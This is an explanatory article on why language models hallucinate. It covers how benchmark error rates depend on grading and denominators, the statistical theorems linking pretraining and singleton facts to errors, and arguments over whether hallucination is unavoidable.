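# Why language models still hallucinate, and what benchmark error rates show

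## What is a hallucination, and how is its rate calculated?

In the study of artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false, or that the model's source does not support. A language model is a program that generates text a piece at a time, using probabilities learned from an enormous body of writing; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are assistants built on such models. Current ones rarely produce gibberish. They do produce wrong dates and invented dissertation titles, in sentences as fluent as the correct ones, so the prose itself gives a reader no warning. (The name is a loose one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that the error has little in common with what people experience when they hallucinate.)

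The meaning of "hallucination" has widened over time. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), machine translation researchers first used the word for output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the original document did not support. Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, it came to cover factual mistakes too. Both senses, unsupported by the source and factually wrong, are still in use, and they need separate names.

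### Factual errors and grounding errors

A factual error is a hallucination that conflicts with facts about the world. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

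A grounding error is a hallucination judged against a supplied or cited source. Liu and colleagues give an invented example in which a model summarises an article about a company called TechCorp. In the article, TechCorp reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, missing analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion, and its chief executive explains the shortfall. The summary gets the revenue right but says that TechCorp beat expectations and that its chief executive praised a strong performance. A reader can identify both errors by checking the summary against the article, without knowing anything else about TechCorp.

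An answer can contradict its source and still be true. Suppose a model reads a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked for his address, replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. Liu and colleagues point out that a summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who tests factual knowledge might not, because it is true. They propose that every test specify its reference world (what counts as true), the part of that world the model can see, and a conflict policy (which source takes priority when sources disagree). Each claim in the output is then labelled true, false or unknown, and the output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In the birthday case the reference is the public record, and the model sees none of it. In the TechCorp case the reference is the article, and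 the model sees all of it. In the Holmes case, the verdict depends only on the conflict policy. *HalluWorld* (2026) applies the scheme to artificial environments whose true state the testers know completely. The best models there made few mistakes about what they had directly observed, and more when they had to remember earlier observations or work out the consequences of an action.

Summarisation researchers are stricter than this scheme on one point. They count an addition that the document neither states nor contradicts as a grounding error, even if the addition is true.

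*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination narrowly, as output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data, and treats factual correctness as a separate problem. In its example, a model whose training data stop in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. The answer is out of date but consistent with the training data, so it doesn't count as a hallucination. The distinction matters in practice because a model can avoid inventing things by declining to answer when unsure, but it needs new information to correct outdated knowledge. Testing for hallucination under this definition requires knowing what was in the training data, and Bang and colleagues have to assume that Wikipedia was. Tests that compare answers with real-world facts don't need that assumption, and they count the Tokyo answer as a factual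 error.

### How models are made, and how they decline to answer

Developers train a model in two broad stages. Pretraining fits it to a very large collection of text and produces a base model, which can continue a passage but does not yet behave as an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant using example conversations and reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred outputs).

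A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer; a standard model answers without one. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a standard model, how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and reached the correct answer, 1. Often a single product can work either way, depending on its settings. GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, combined a fast model and a deeper reasoning model with a router that chose between them.

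An abstention is a response in which the model declines to answer or says that it does not know. Abstention rates vary widely between models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, while the older o4-mini abstained on 1%.

A model is well calibrated when the probability it assigns to its answers matches how often they are right. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced SimpleQA, explains that if a model is perfectly calibrated, 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. The paper also measured calibration without asking the model for its confidence, by asking each question 100 times and checking whether the more frequent answers were more often right. A model can be well calibrated without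 knowing much, for example if it gets one question in ten right and gives its answers a 10% chance of being correct.

### Grading a question and choosing a denominator

Most published factual error rates come from questions with a fixed reference answer. A grader model, usually a second language model, compares each response with the reference and grades it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a 6,000-question test of specialist knowledge, uses four grades. In one example, the question is about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A response of "24.8" is correct. "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but less precise than the question requires. "28.0" is wrong. A response that the model cannot be certain without a reliable source counts as not attempted.

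Tests draw the lines between grades differently, so a tentative guess may count as an error on one test and as an abstention on another. SimpleQA has no partial grade, and an incomplete answer counts as "not attempted" as long as nothing in it contradicts the reference answer. A response that names the right footballer but adds, with some doubt, that another player also scored is graded as incorrect. The AA-Omniscience grader is instructed to mark a response as not attempted if it disclaims knowledge and then offers two possible names, only one of them correct.

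Write c for the number of correct answers, p for partial, w for wrong and a for not attempted. The four rates that matter are then:

| Rate | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / (c + p + w + a) | Correct answers among all questions |
| Overall error rate | w / (c + p + w + a) | Wrong answers among all questions |
| Error rate when answering | w / (c + p + w) | Wrong answers among attempted questions |
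| Omniscience hallucination rate | w / (p + w + a) | Wrong answers among all responses that were not correct |

The three error rates have the same numerator and differ only in their denominators. The overall error rate equals the Omniscience rate multiplied by (1 − accuracy), which is useful when reading published tables.

The Omniscience rate is the easiest of these to misread because it measures only how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. A model that gets 90% of questions right, never abstains and gives no partial answers has an Omniscience rate of 100%, because all its misses are wrong answers. A model that abstains from every question is useless but has a rate of zero.

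"Hallucination rate" is also calculated differently in different benchmarks. In the short-answer part of HalluLens, it is the share of attempted questions that a model gets wrong. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, declined 57% of the questions and answered 32% correctly. It was wrong on 27% of the questions it attempted. The same responses give an error rate of about 12% across all questions, and a hallucination rate of about 17% by the Omniscience formula.

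Accuracy does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. Kalai and colleagues found that most popular tests use binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Jackson and colleagues add a net score, 100 × (c − w) / (c + p + w + a), under which answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. A test can require more confidence by stating a confidence target, the probability of being right below which abstaining scores better than answering. If a correct answer earns one point, a 90% target requires a nine-point penalty for each wrong answer.

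### Long answers

A biography or a report contains dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, so a single grade loses most of the information. To avoid this, testers use one of two rates. The per-claim rate divides the number of false or unsupported claims by the number of claims checked. The per-response rate divides the number of responses with at least one such claim by the number of responses. Liu and colleagues break the TechCorp summary into three claims, two of them false, so its per-claim rate is 67%. The per-response rate counts the whole summary as one bad response.

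For the long-answer part of HalluLens, Bang and colleagues had a language model split each answer into small checkable claims, then checked each claim against passages from Wikipedia. On average, 71% of the claims in an answer from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, were supported, and roughly 29% were not. Because a model can raise the supported share by writing very little, they also scored the number of supported claims in each answer, up to 32.

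The two rates can sit far apart. If each claim has a probability q of being false, independently of the rest, a response with n claims has a probability of 1 − (1 − q)^n of containing at least one falsehood. With q at 2% and n at 30, that is 45%. (Where errors bunch together in a few bad responses, the per-response rate is lower.)

People sometimes confuse the share of claims that are wrong with the share of responses that contain an error. *GPT-5 Is Here*, a newsletter post from The Algorithmic Bridge, reported that GPT-5 hallucinated 26% less than GPT-4o (11.6% against 20.6%) and that GPT-5 with reasoning hallucinated 65% less than o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model (4.8% against 22%). But a fall from 20.6% to 11.6% is a 44% reduction, and a fall from 22% to 4.8% is a 78% reduction. The post had put the relative reduction in wrong claims next to the share of responses that contained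 an error.

### Two models, three rankings

The March 2026 *AA-Omniscience* results show how much the choice of denominator can affect a hallucination rate. They come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and employs Jackson and colleagues. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 55.3% and an Omniscience rate of 49.9%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, with reasoning switched off, had an accuracy of only 13.7% but an Omniscience rate of 24.7%, so it looks about twice as trustworthy on the Omniscience rate alone.

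The counts follow from the published rates. Gemini got 3,315 of the 6,000 questions right and gave wrong answers to 49.9% of the remaining 2,685, or 1,339. Haiku got 820 right and gave wrong answers to 24.7% of the remaining 5,180, or 1,280.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Claude 4.5 Haiku (non-reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,315 | 820 |
| Wrong | 1,339 | 1,280 |
| Partial or not attempted | 1,346 | 3,900 |
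| Overall error rate | 22.3% | 21.3% |
| Error rate when answering, leaving partial answers aside | 28.8% | 61.0% |
| Omniscience hallucination rate | 49.9% | 24.7% |

The two models gave almost the same number of wrong answers over the whole test. Haiku had a low Omniscience rate because it abstained on most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and there were a great many of those. When it did answer, it was wrong about three times in five, compared with fewer than three in ten for Gemini.

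The table's error rate when answering excludes partial answers because accuracy and the Omniscience rate alone are not enough to separate them from abstentions. This exclusion is very unlikely to change the ranking. Haiku's rate would fall to Gemini's 28.8% only if about 2,350 of its responses were partial answers, nearly three times as many as it got fully right.

Which rate to prefer depends on how the model is used. Someone who reads an answer and acts on it should care most about the error rate when answering, and Gemini is much safer by that measure. A developer who sends every question the model declines to answer to a search engine may reasonably prefer Haiku, and Jackson and colleagues suggest models of its type for this use.

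A hallucination rate depends on the task as much as on the denominator. In the March 2026 data, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an Omniscience rate of 82%. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reported a rate of 1.4% for GPT-5 from Vectara, a company that runs a leaderboard for grounding errors. Omniscience asks specialist questions that the model must answer from memory, and its rate is a share of only the responses that were not correct, whereas Vectara's test gives the model the source. A benchmark's questions can also change while its name stays the same. In October 2026, for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell although the models had not changed. Readers therefore can't tell from a rate of 1.4% or 82% how often GPT-5 will be wrong for a given user unless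 they know what the model had to do and which responses the testers divided by.

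## Why does training on text lead a model to state falsehoods?

Pretraining text contains mistakes, and a base model learns some of them. Cleaning the data would not eliminate hallucination, however. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that did well at pretraining would still state falsehoods even if every document in its training set were true, and they derive a minimum rate at which it would do so.

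The condition "had done well at pretraining" is essential because it is easy to build a model that never errs. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements, and neither does one that only recites documents from an error-free training set. But both do badly at pretraining, where the goal is to give each piece of text a probability that matches how often people write it. A model that matched those probabilities perfectly would also make no errors, but it would need an impractically large training set. The proof applies to models that predict text well after seeing a finite amount of it.

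### The Is-It-Valid problem

Kalai and colleagues compare generating a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Generating is harder, roughly because a model that produces only valid statements must already have some way of telling them from invalid ones. Researchers have studied errors of judgement (classification errors) for decades, so a link between the two tasks lets them apply what they know to generation.

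The setup starts with a set of plausible strings, which are well-formed statements. Each string belongs either to V, the set of valid strings, which includes "I don't know", or to E, the set of errors. The training text is drawn from a distribution p, which gives errors zero probability. The base model has its own distribution, p̂, and generates the string x with probability p̂(x). The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to the strings in E.

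Suppose a tester flips a fair coin. On heads, she draws a string from p, which produces only valid strings. On tails, she picks one of the errors, each with equal probability. The Is-It-Valid problem is to decide whether the string is valid.

Any base model can serve as a classifier for this problem. Look up the probability the model gives to the string, and call the string valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Otherwise call it an error. (The threshold is the probability each error would have if the model generated nothing but errors, all equally often.) Write err_iiv for the share of the tester's strings that this classifier gets wrong. Corollary 1 of the paper states that, for any error-free training distribution and any base model,

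err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If A is the set of strings above the threshold, δ is |p̂(A) − p(A)|, the absolute difference between how often the model generates those strings and how often they occur in the training distribution.

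The proof is short. The classifier can go wrong by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid string.

- If it accepts an error, the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, while the tester presents it with a probability of only 1/(2|E|). Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.
- If it rejects valid strings, those strings lie at or below the threshold. The model generates strings from that region about as often as the training distribution does, give or take δ. Valid strings can account for very little of this output, since there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output from that region must be errors.

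The inequality can be illustrated with a single birthday. Suppose the only question is when one person was born, the training distribution always gives the right date, and the model has learned what a date looks like but nothing about this person. It gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, and the classifier rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the correct date, which the tester presents half the time, so err_iiv is 50%. No string is above the threshold, so δ is zero. With the correct date as the only valid string, Corollary 1 implies that the model's error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

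The argument doesn't depend on the model's architecture or on its writing one word at a time. Any probability distribution over whole documents is equivalent to one over successive words, and Kalai and colleagues point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time. This rules out, as a statistical cause, the popular explanation that a model hallucinates because the words it has already written force it to supply a detail, such as a date after "Adam Kalai was born on". A particular architecture may still add errors of its own.

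### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Corollary 1 is useful only if δ, the measure of miscalibration, is small. If the model in the birthday example always abstained, all of its output would be a string that never occurs in the training distribution, so δ would be 100% and the lower bound on its error rate would fall below zero. A model can therefore avoid the errors that the bound implies only by being miscalibrated, which pretraining discourages.

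The usual pretraining objective is cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over text from the training distribution. It is high when the model gives low probability to text that people wrote. Let A be the set of strings to which the model gives a probability above the threshold, and suppose that A makes up 60% of the model's output but only 50% of the training distribution. If we multiply the model's probabilities for strings in A by a factor s, then rescale all probabilities so that they sum to 1, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to s is exactly p̂(A) − p(A) at s = 1, where the model is unchanged. Here the slope is 0.10, so making s slightly smaller than 1 would lower the cross-entropy, which means training has not reached a minimum. At a minimum the slope is zero, and so is δ, the size of the gap between p̂(A) and p(A). This holds for any family of models flexible enough to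 make such an adjustment. Actual training stops near a minimum, so we should expect δ to be small rather than zero.

This is a weak form of calibration because it concerns a single threshold. Kalai and colleagues also offer some evidence that real base models are calibrated. In a chart from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions tracks its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. The chart is suggestive, but choosing among four options is a different task from generating text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, reproduces the chart with that caveat.

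### Facts with no pattern

By Corollary 1, a calibrated model makes errors wherever valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart. Base models rarely misspell words, because spelling has patterns that they can learn from a finite amount of text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so memorising ten thousand of them doesn't help someone guess the next one.

Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary. In their definition, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of equally likely candidates and independently of every other answer. Some questions appear in the training distribution far more often than others. Einstein's birthday, for example, may appear thousands of times and a private citizen's once, in an obituary. For each question, the text contains the correct answer with some fixed probability and otherwise contains an abstention.

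How often the model errs on these facts depends on how many of them were missing from its training data. We can estimate this from the training data itself, using a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The method estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next example drawn from a source will be one that has not appeared so far. The estimate is the share of examples so far that appeared exactly once.

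To see why this works, take an item that has probability q of being any given example. The chance that it is absent from N examples is (1 − q)^N, so it adds q(1 − q)^N to the expected missing mass. The chance that it appears exactly once is Nq(1 − q)^(N−1), so, after dividing by N, it adds q(1 − q)^(N−1) to the expected share of one-off examples. The two quantities differ only by a factor of 1 − q, which is almost 1 for a rare item. Under the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use, an estimate from a million examples has a 99% probability of being within about 0.6 percentage points of the truth.

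The singleton rate applies this idea to questions and answers. It is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. If ten examples give Einstein's birthday seven times and three other people's birthdays once each, the singleton rate is 3/10, even though three of the four people appear only once.

For a question the training data never answered, the model's classifier can do no better than chance. The proof relies on a neat observation here. The model's output can't depend on an answer it never saw, so one may as well imagine that nature picks the answer after training is over. Whatever the model has settled on by then, its classifier will on average be wrong half the time. Doubling that half, as in Corollary 1, gives an error rate close to the whole of the missing mass, and the singleton rate estimates the missing mass.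 Theorem 2 makes this exact. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and an abstention.

Take a singleton rate of 20% and birthdays, which have 364 wrong dates each. The term 2/|E| is then about half a percentage point. The term in N, a penalty for having a finite sample, matters much more:

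| Training examples | Finite-sample penalty (percentage points) | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 | none (the bound is below zero) |
| 1 million | 11.8 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 19.3% |

The figures are guaranteed minimum error rates, and they rise because the guarantee gets tighter as the sample grows, not because models trained on more data make more errors. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can do nearly as well as the bound allows. Their example model memorises every answer in the training data. For other questions, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise guesses at random. At a singleton rate of 20%, its error rate is at most about 21.2% with a million examples and 20.1% with a hundred million. So for a hundred million examples, the lowest error rate a calibrated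 model can achieve lies between 18.0% and 20.1%. According to the paper's introduction, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of them appear once. This summary leaves out the correction terms, but they hardly matter for a large corpus.

The memorising model also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text does not eliminate falsehoods. In this setting, how often "I don't know" follows a question does not depend on whether a particular model's training data included the answer. A calibrated model learns to abstain at that same rate, and the rest of the time it has to name a date, whether or not its training data included the correct one.

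Reciting the training data also avoids the bound only by making the model miscalibrated. A model that only repeats documents it has seen gives no probability to new ones, although they make up part of what people write. Its miscalibration equals the missing mass, which is just enough to reduce the bound to zero.

Kalai and Vempala had already proved a similar bound for models that generate text without being asked a question and never abstain. In their main example, people post about what they ate, where, when and why. If half of such posts report something that appears only once in the training data, about half of the posts that a calibrated model generates on the subject will be false. Their theorem subtracts a different correction from the bound, equal to 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. This ratio is tiny for meals, but for birthdays it is 1 to 364, which makes the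 correction 82 percentage points and leaves almost nothing of the bound. The 2025 theorem replaces this correction with 2/364, so its bound is still useful for birthdays. The older bound also assumes that unseen facts are, on average, all equally likely to come up. *Innovation* (2026), a later mathematical analysis, notes that without this assumption the correction grows with the size of the corpus until the bound becomes vacuous.

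### A test in small models

The proof that a calibrated model must err on unseen facts leaves open whether the singleton rate drives errors in practice. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this by building training sets in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. They used a heavy-tailed distribution to set the number of copies of each fact, then drew training examples at random from the copies. Changing the distribution's shape let them vary the singleton rate, which they call the monofact rate, across almost its whole range.

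The simplest models tested were bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the item before it. The facts came from the film database IMDb, and each listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Each model trained on 10,000 facts and then generated 10,000 lists in the same format. A generated list that matched no real entry, such as one crediting *Dune: Part Two* to Christopher Nolan, counted as a hallucination. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

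That is half the slope one would expect if the hallucination rate equalled the singleton rate. The result is consistent with the theorem only because the bound subtracts miscalibration, and the models became less calibrated as the singleton rate rose. Miao and Kearns say they used the inequality as a guide and did not strictly check it, because the coefficients varied greatly with the type of model and the data. Their experiments are much stronger evidence that hallucination rises with the singleton rate than of how much it rises.

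They then changed calibration while holding the singleton rate fixed. After training a bigram model, they gave some training examples extra weight, which made the model overconfident about them. In some cases, giving extra weight to 312 of 5,000 examples halved hallucination. The overconfident model produced more facts it had seen often and fewer of the uncertain statements it could not sort into true and false.

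A more realistic experiment used four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families, which predate ChatGPT, and fine-tuned them on 10,000 invented biographies containing details such as birth date, home town and employer. In the smallest T5 model, at a singleton rate of 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times in the last part of training reduced hallucination by roughly 40%. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current assistants, the same late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8 to 10%. Repeating examples at both the start and the end did not help in any of the four models.

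After the 40% reduction, the model's accuracy on direct questions was the same as before, but a model given ordinary training kept improving and ended up more accurate. Miao and Kearns describe the reduction as involving no loss of accuracy, which is true only in comparison with the model's earlier level. They also warn that a model may start bringing up the repeated facts where they don't belong.

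*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the 2025 paper, says that this work "largely corroborates" its account. That seems fair for the trend, but the work is not strong independent confirmation. The models were small, the facts were highly regular, and the language models learned them in fine-tuning rather than in pretraining. The work's two listed reviewers are also given as A.K. at OpenAI and S.S.V. at Georgia Tech, which match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala.

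### Errors on facts that do have a pattern

Singletons, the facts that appear only once in training data, can't explain every hallucination. Country capitals appear often, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. But the titles of books and articles also tend to appear many times, on authors' web pages, in CVs and in reference lists, and invented references have been one of the most notorious kinds of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala concluded that these errors were not statistically necessary and suggested limited capacity as one possible cause, because a model has to store a vast range of other information in the same parameters. Kalai and colleagues likewise observe that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

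Corollary 1 also applies when a classifier fails because it is a poor fit for the problem, not only when data are missing. Suppose that every question has exactly one correct answer among C options, and let opt be the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given type can achieve with its best threshold. Every model of that type then has an error rate of at least 2(1 − 1/C) × opt.

The paper's example is the trigram model, a standard design of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. Suppose the openings are "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", and the possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind". The model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it can't distinguish them, and opt is 1/2. With two options, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 1/2. More training text would not help, because "She" and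 "He" fall outside the two-word window. A longer window would help, but for such models the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the window's length.

Letter counting, which DeepSeek-V3 got wrong, is a modern counterpart. Kalai and colleagues also asked Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and got answers as high as 6 and 7. The question itself contains the word, but language models process text as tokens, which are chunks of several letters, so DEEPSEEK reaches the model as something like D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1 successfully spelled the word out. Assuming that it and V3 had similar training data, this suggests that V3 failed because of how it represents words, not because it lacked information.

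Some questions are too computationally hard for any model to answer. For example, training text might contain many encrypted messages, each followed by its correct decryption. If the cipher is secure, no efficient program can tell a correct decryption from a random message without the key. A calibrated model learns from this text to reply with a decryption, and if there are many possible messages, nearly all of its replies will be wrong. "I don't know" would be a valid reply, but it never appears in the training text.

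Models also make errors on questions that differ from anything in their training data, a problem called distribution shift. Kalai and colleagues give the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be rare enough in training text that some models get it wrong. A prompt can also rest on a false premise. Kalai and Vempala's example is "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which may have no true continuation.

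Finally, the training data itself contains errors. Base models reproduce common misconceptions and conspiracy theories because people write them down, and the text also goes out of date. Kalai and colleagues don't attempt a theorem about this, since its effect is obvious. Post-training removes some of these errors, and developers can also reduce them by choosing better text, which isn't true of missing facts.

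### Where real training departs from the theorem

Theorem 2 is a result about an idealised source of text, and real training differs from it in ways that push in different directions.

In the theorem, the training text contains no errors and each fact is worded in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination where these assumptions fail. On the other hand, few facts are completely arbitrary, and the more regular facts are, the fewer errors a model has to make. Kalai and Vempala give the example of people who eat the same lunch every day in the same place. A model can learn the habit and make correct statements about lunches it never read about.

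The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent draws from a source that never changes. In real corpora, documents are copied from one another and facts change over time. Copying interferes with Turing's estimate. If ten websites carry the same obituary, the birthday in it is no longer a singleton, but the nine copies provide no information about how many other birthdays are missing. Developers remove many duplicates before training, which brings the data closer to the theorem's assumptions but also raises the singleton rate. Based on their results, Miao and Kearns suggest that removing every duplicate may be a mistake, though they acknowledge that developers have good reason to do it, since duplicates can lead models to memorise text instead of learning general rules.

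Another assumption, which Kalai and colleagues call unrealistic, is that users ask the questions found in the training text, in the same proportions. This affects any comparison between the theorem and a benchmark, because err is an average weighted by how often each question comes up. A famous person's birthday therefore counts more than an obscure person's. The same model would have a much higher error rate on a test made up of obscure questions.

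The singleton rate of 20% and the figure of one half for lunches are illustrations. Neither paper measures the singleton rate in an actual model's training data, and it is unclear how quickly that rate falls as corpora grow. Kalai and Vempala note that in many large datasets, a constant fraction of distinct entities appears exactly once, however much data one collects. But the singleton rate is a fraction of all examples, so it can keep falling even when the fraction of entities stays constant.

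The largest departure from Theorem 2's setting is that people use assistants, not base models, and post-training replaces cross-entropy with objectives that need not keep δ small. An assistant could in principle give up calibration in the theorem's sense and abstain on every birthday it had not learned. Theorem 2 therefore explains where the tendency to guess comes from, but it doesn't by itself show that errors are unavoidable in the finished product. Part of the reason assistants still guess must be how developers train and grade them after pretraining.

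## Are hallucinations unavoidable in any language model?

The pretraining theorems apply to base models. A common and much broader claim is that language models will always hallucinate, whatever engineers do, because they generate text from probabilities. People defend this claim with three different arguments. The first is that choosing words at random causes hallucinations. The second, from the theory of computation, is that no program can answer every question correctly. The third is that a model able to produce the full range of valid statements must also produce some invalid ones.

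### Random sampling

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. The software can instead always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. In principle, the same prompt then always produces the same answer.

Random sampling causes some errors. Suppose a model gives the right date a probability of 60% and a wrong date 40%. Sampling produces the wrong date four times in ten. Greedy decoding removes this variation by always choosing the most probable answer, so it produces the right date every time. But if the probabilities were reversed, it would produce the wrong date every time.

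Suppose a calibrated model faces many questions on which it splits 60/40 between two answers. The more likely answer is right 60% of the time, so greedy decoding gets 40% of the questions wrong, while sampling gets 48% wrong (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6). Greedy decoding doesn't help with a birthday that was missing from the training data, because the model assigns no date a higher probability than the others.

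Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable next word at each step, can also miss an abstention to which the model assigns a high probability. Suppose the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 40% and spreads the other 60% evenly over 365 dates. "I don't know" is by far the most probable complete response. But if every dated answer begins with "He was born on", that opening has a probability of 60%, so greedy decoding will choose it and then have to name a date.

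Randomness plays no part in the other two arguments. The best-known impossibility proof covers models at any sampling setting, including greedy decoding.

### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli proved this result in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). It has four premises:

- A trained model is a program that, given any string of text, eventually stops and returns one string. Its architecture doesn't matter.
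- The truth is a function, f, that assigns exactly one correct output to every input. It can be any function that a program could compute.
- The model learns about f only from examples of inputs with their correct outputs. It may see as many as it needs, but only a finite number before people start using it.
- The model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, there is at least one input on which its output differs from f's.

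The proof begins with a numbered list of models, with each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and a numbered list of all possible inputs. The models' answers to these inputs form an infinite table. The table below shows its first few rows and columns, with invented answers. Changing each answer on the diagonal, here by adding one, gives f.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
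|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 7 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **9** | 1 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 9 | **2** |
| Truth (f) | 5 | 10 | 3 |

Model 0 is wrong on question 0, model 1 on question 1, and model 2 on question 2. Model 2 gets question 0 right, but it is still wrong on question 2. Every model on the list is wrong at least once, no matter how long the list is.

The result becomes stronger if the correct answer to question 2 differs from the answers of models 0, 1 and 2, and so on down the list. Each model is then wrong on infinitely many questions, because it is wrong on every question from its own number onwards. The argument works for any list of models that a program can generate. Xu and colleagues point out that one such list includes every current model, because current models all run within a certain time limit. The argument also works for a single model if the list consists of that model's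 training stages.

The proof takes the models first and then constructs a truth that contradicts them, which is a weakness because real facts, such as the chemical symbol for gold, don't depend on what any model answers. Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it. This means that no model can solve every computable problem, but not that any particular falsehood was unavoidable. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't explain errors on problems within a model's computational ability. Adam Kalai's birthday is such a problem, since a program with a table of birthdays could answer it.

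They do identify some real tasks that are out of reach. One is to list every string of length n made from two letters. There are more than a billion such strings at n = 30, and the number doubles each time n increases by one. Another is to decide whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another, which no program can do in every case. The theorem doesn't cover models that get information about f in other ways, such as from a database, although no database would settle every question of first-order logic.

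### What abstention changes

In this proof, f allows only one correct output per question, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless f returns it. Under the usual definition, an abstention is not a hallucination. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They maintain that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world", which means that its answer would be wrong under some possible truth, though not necessarily the actual one.

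In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026), Takuma Imamura works out how much of the limit remains when a system may abstain. The questions have yes-or-no answers, and only a wrong "yes" or "no" counts as a hallucination. In a standard formal theory of arithmetic, some statements have a proof, others have a refutation, and the rest have neither. Suppose a program always responds with "yes", "no" or an abstention. If it said "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, with any response allowed for the rest, the statements that received a "yes" would form a set that a program can compute, containing everything provable and nothing refutable. Logicians proved decades ago that no such set exists. A program that always responds and never hallucinates must therefore abstain on some statements that have a proof or a refutation.

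This limitation is real, but it arises only in certain domains. It doesn't arise in arithmetic with addition alone, because a program can in principle decide every statement there. It also doesn't arise for any finite collection of questions, because a program can store the answers. Imamura notes that the theorem doesn't estimate how often deployed models hallucinate.

### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

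The 2025 survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* treats Xu and colleagues' theorem as a practical limit "rooted in the very nature of computability". It concludes that developers should aim to manage hallucination, since they can't eliminate it. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), Suzuki, He and colleagues accept the theorem but reject the view that it sets a practical limit.

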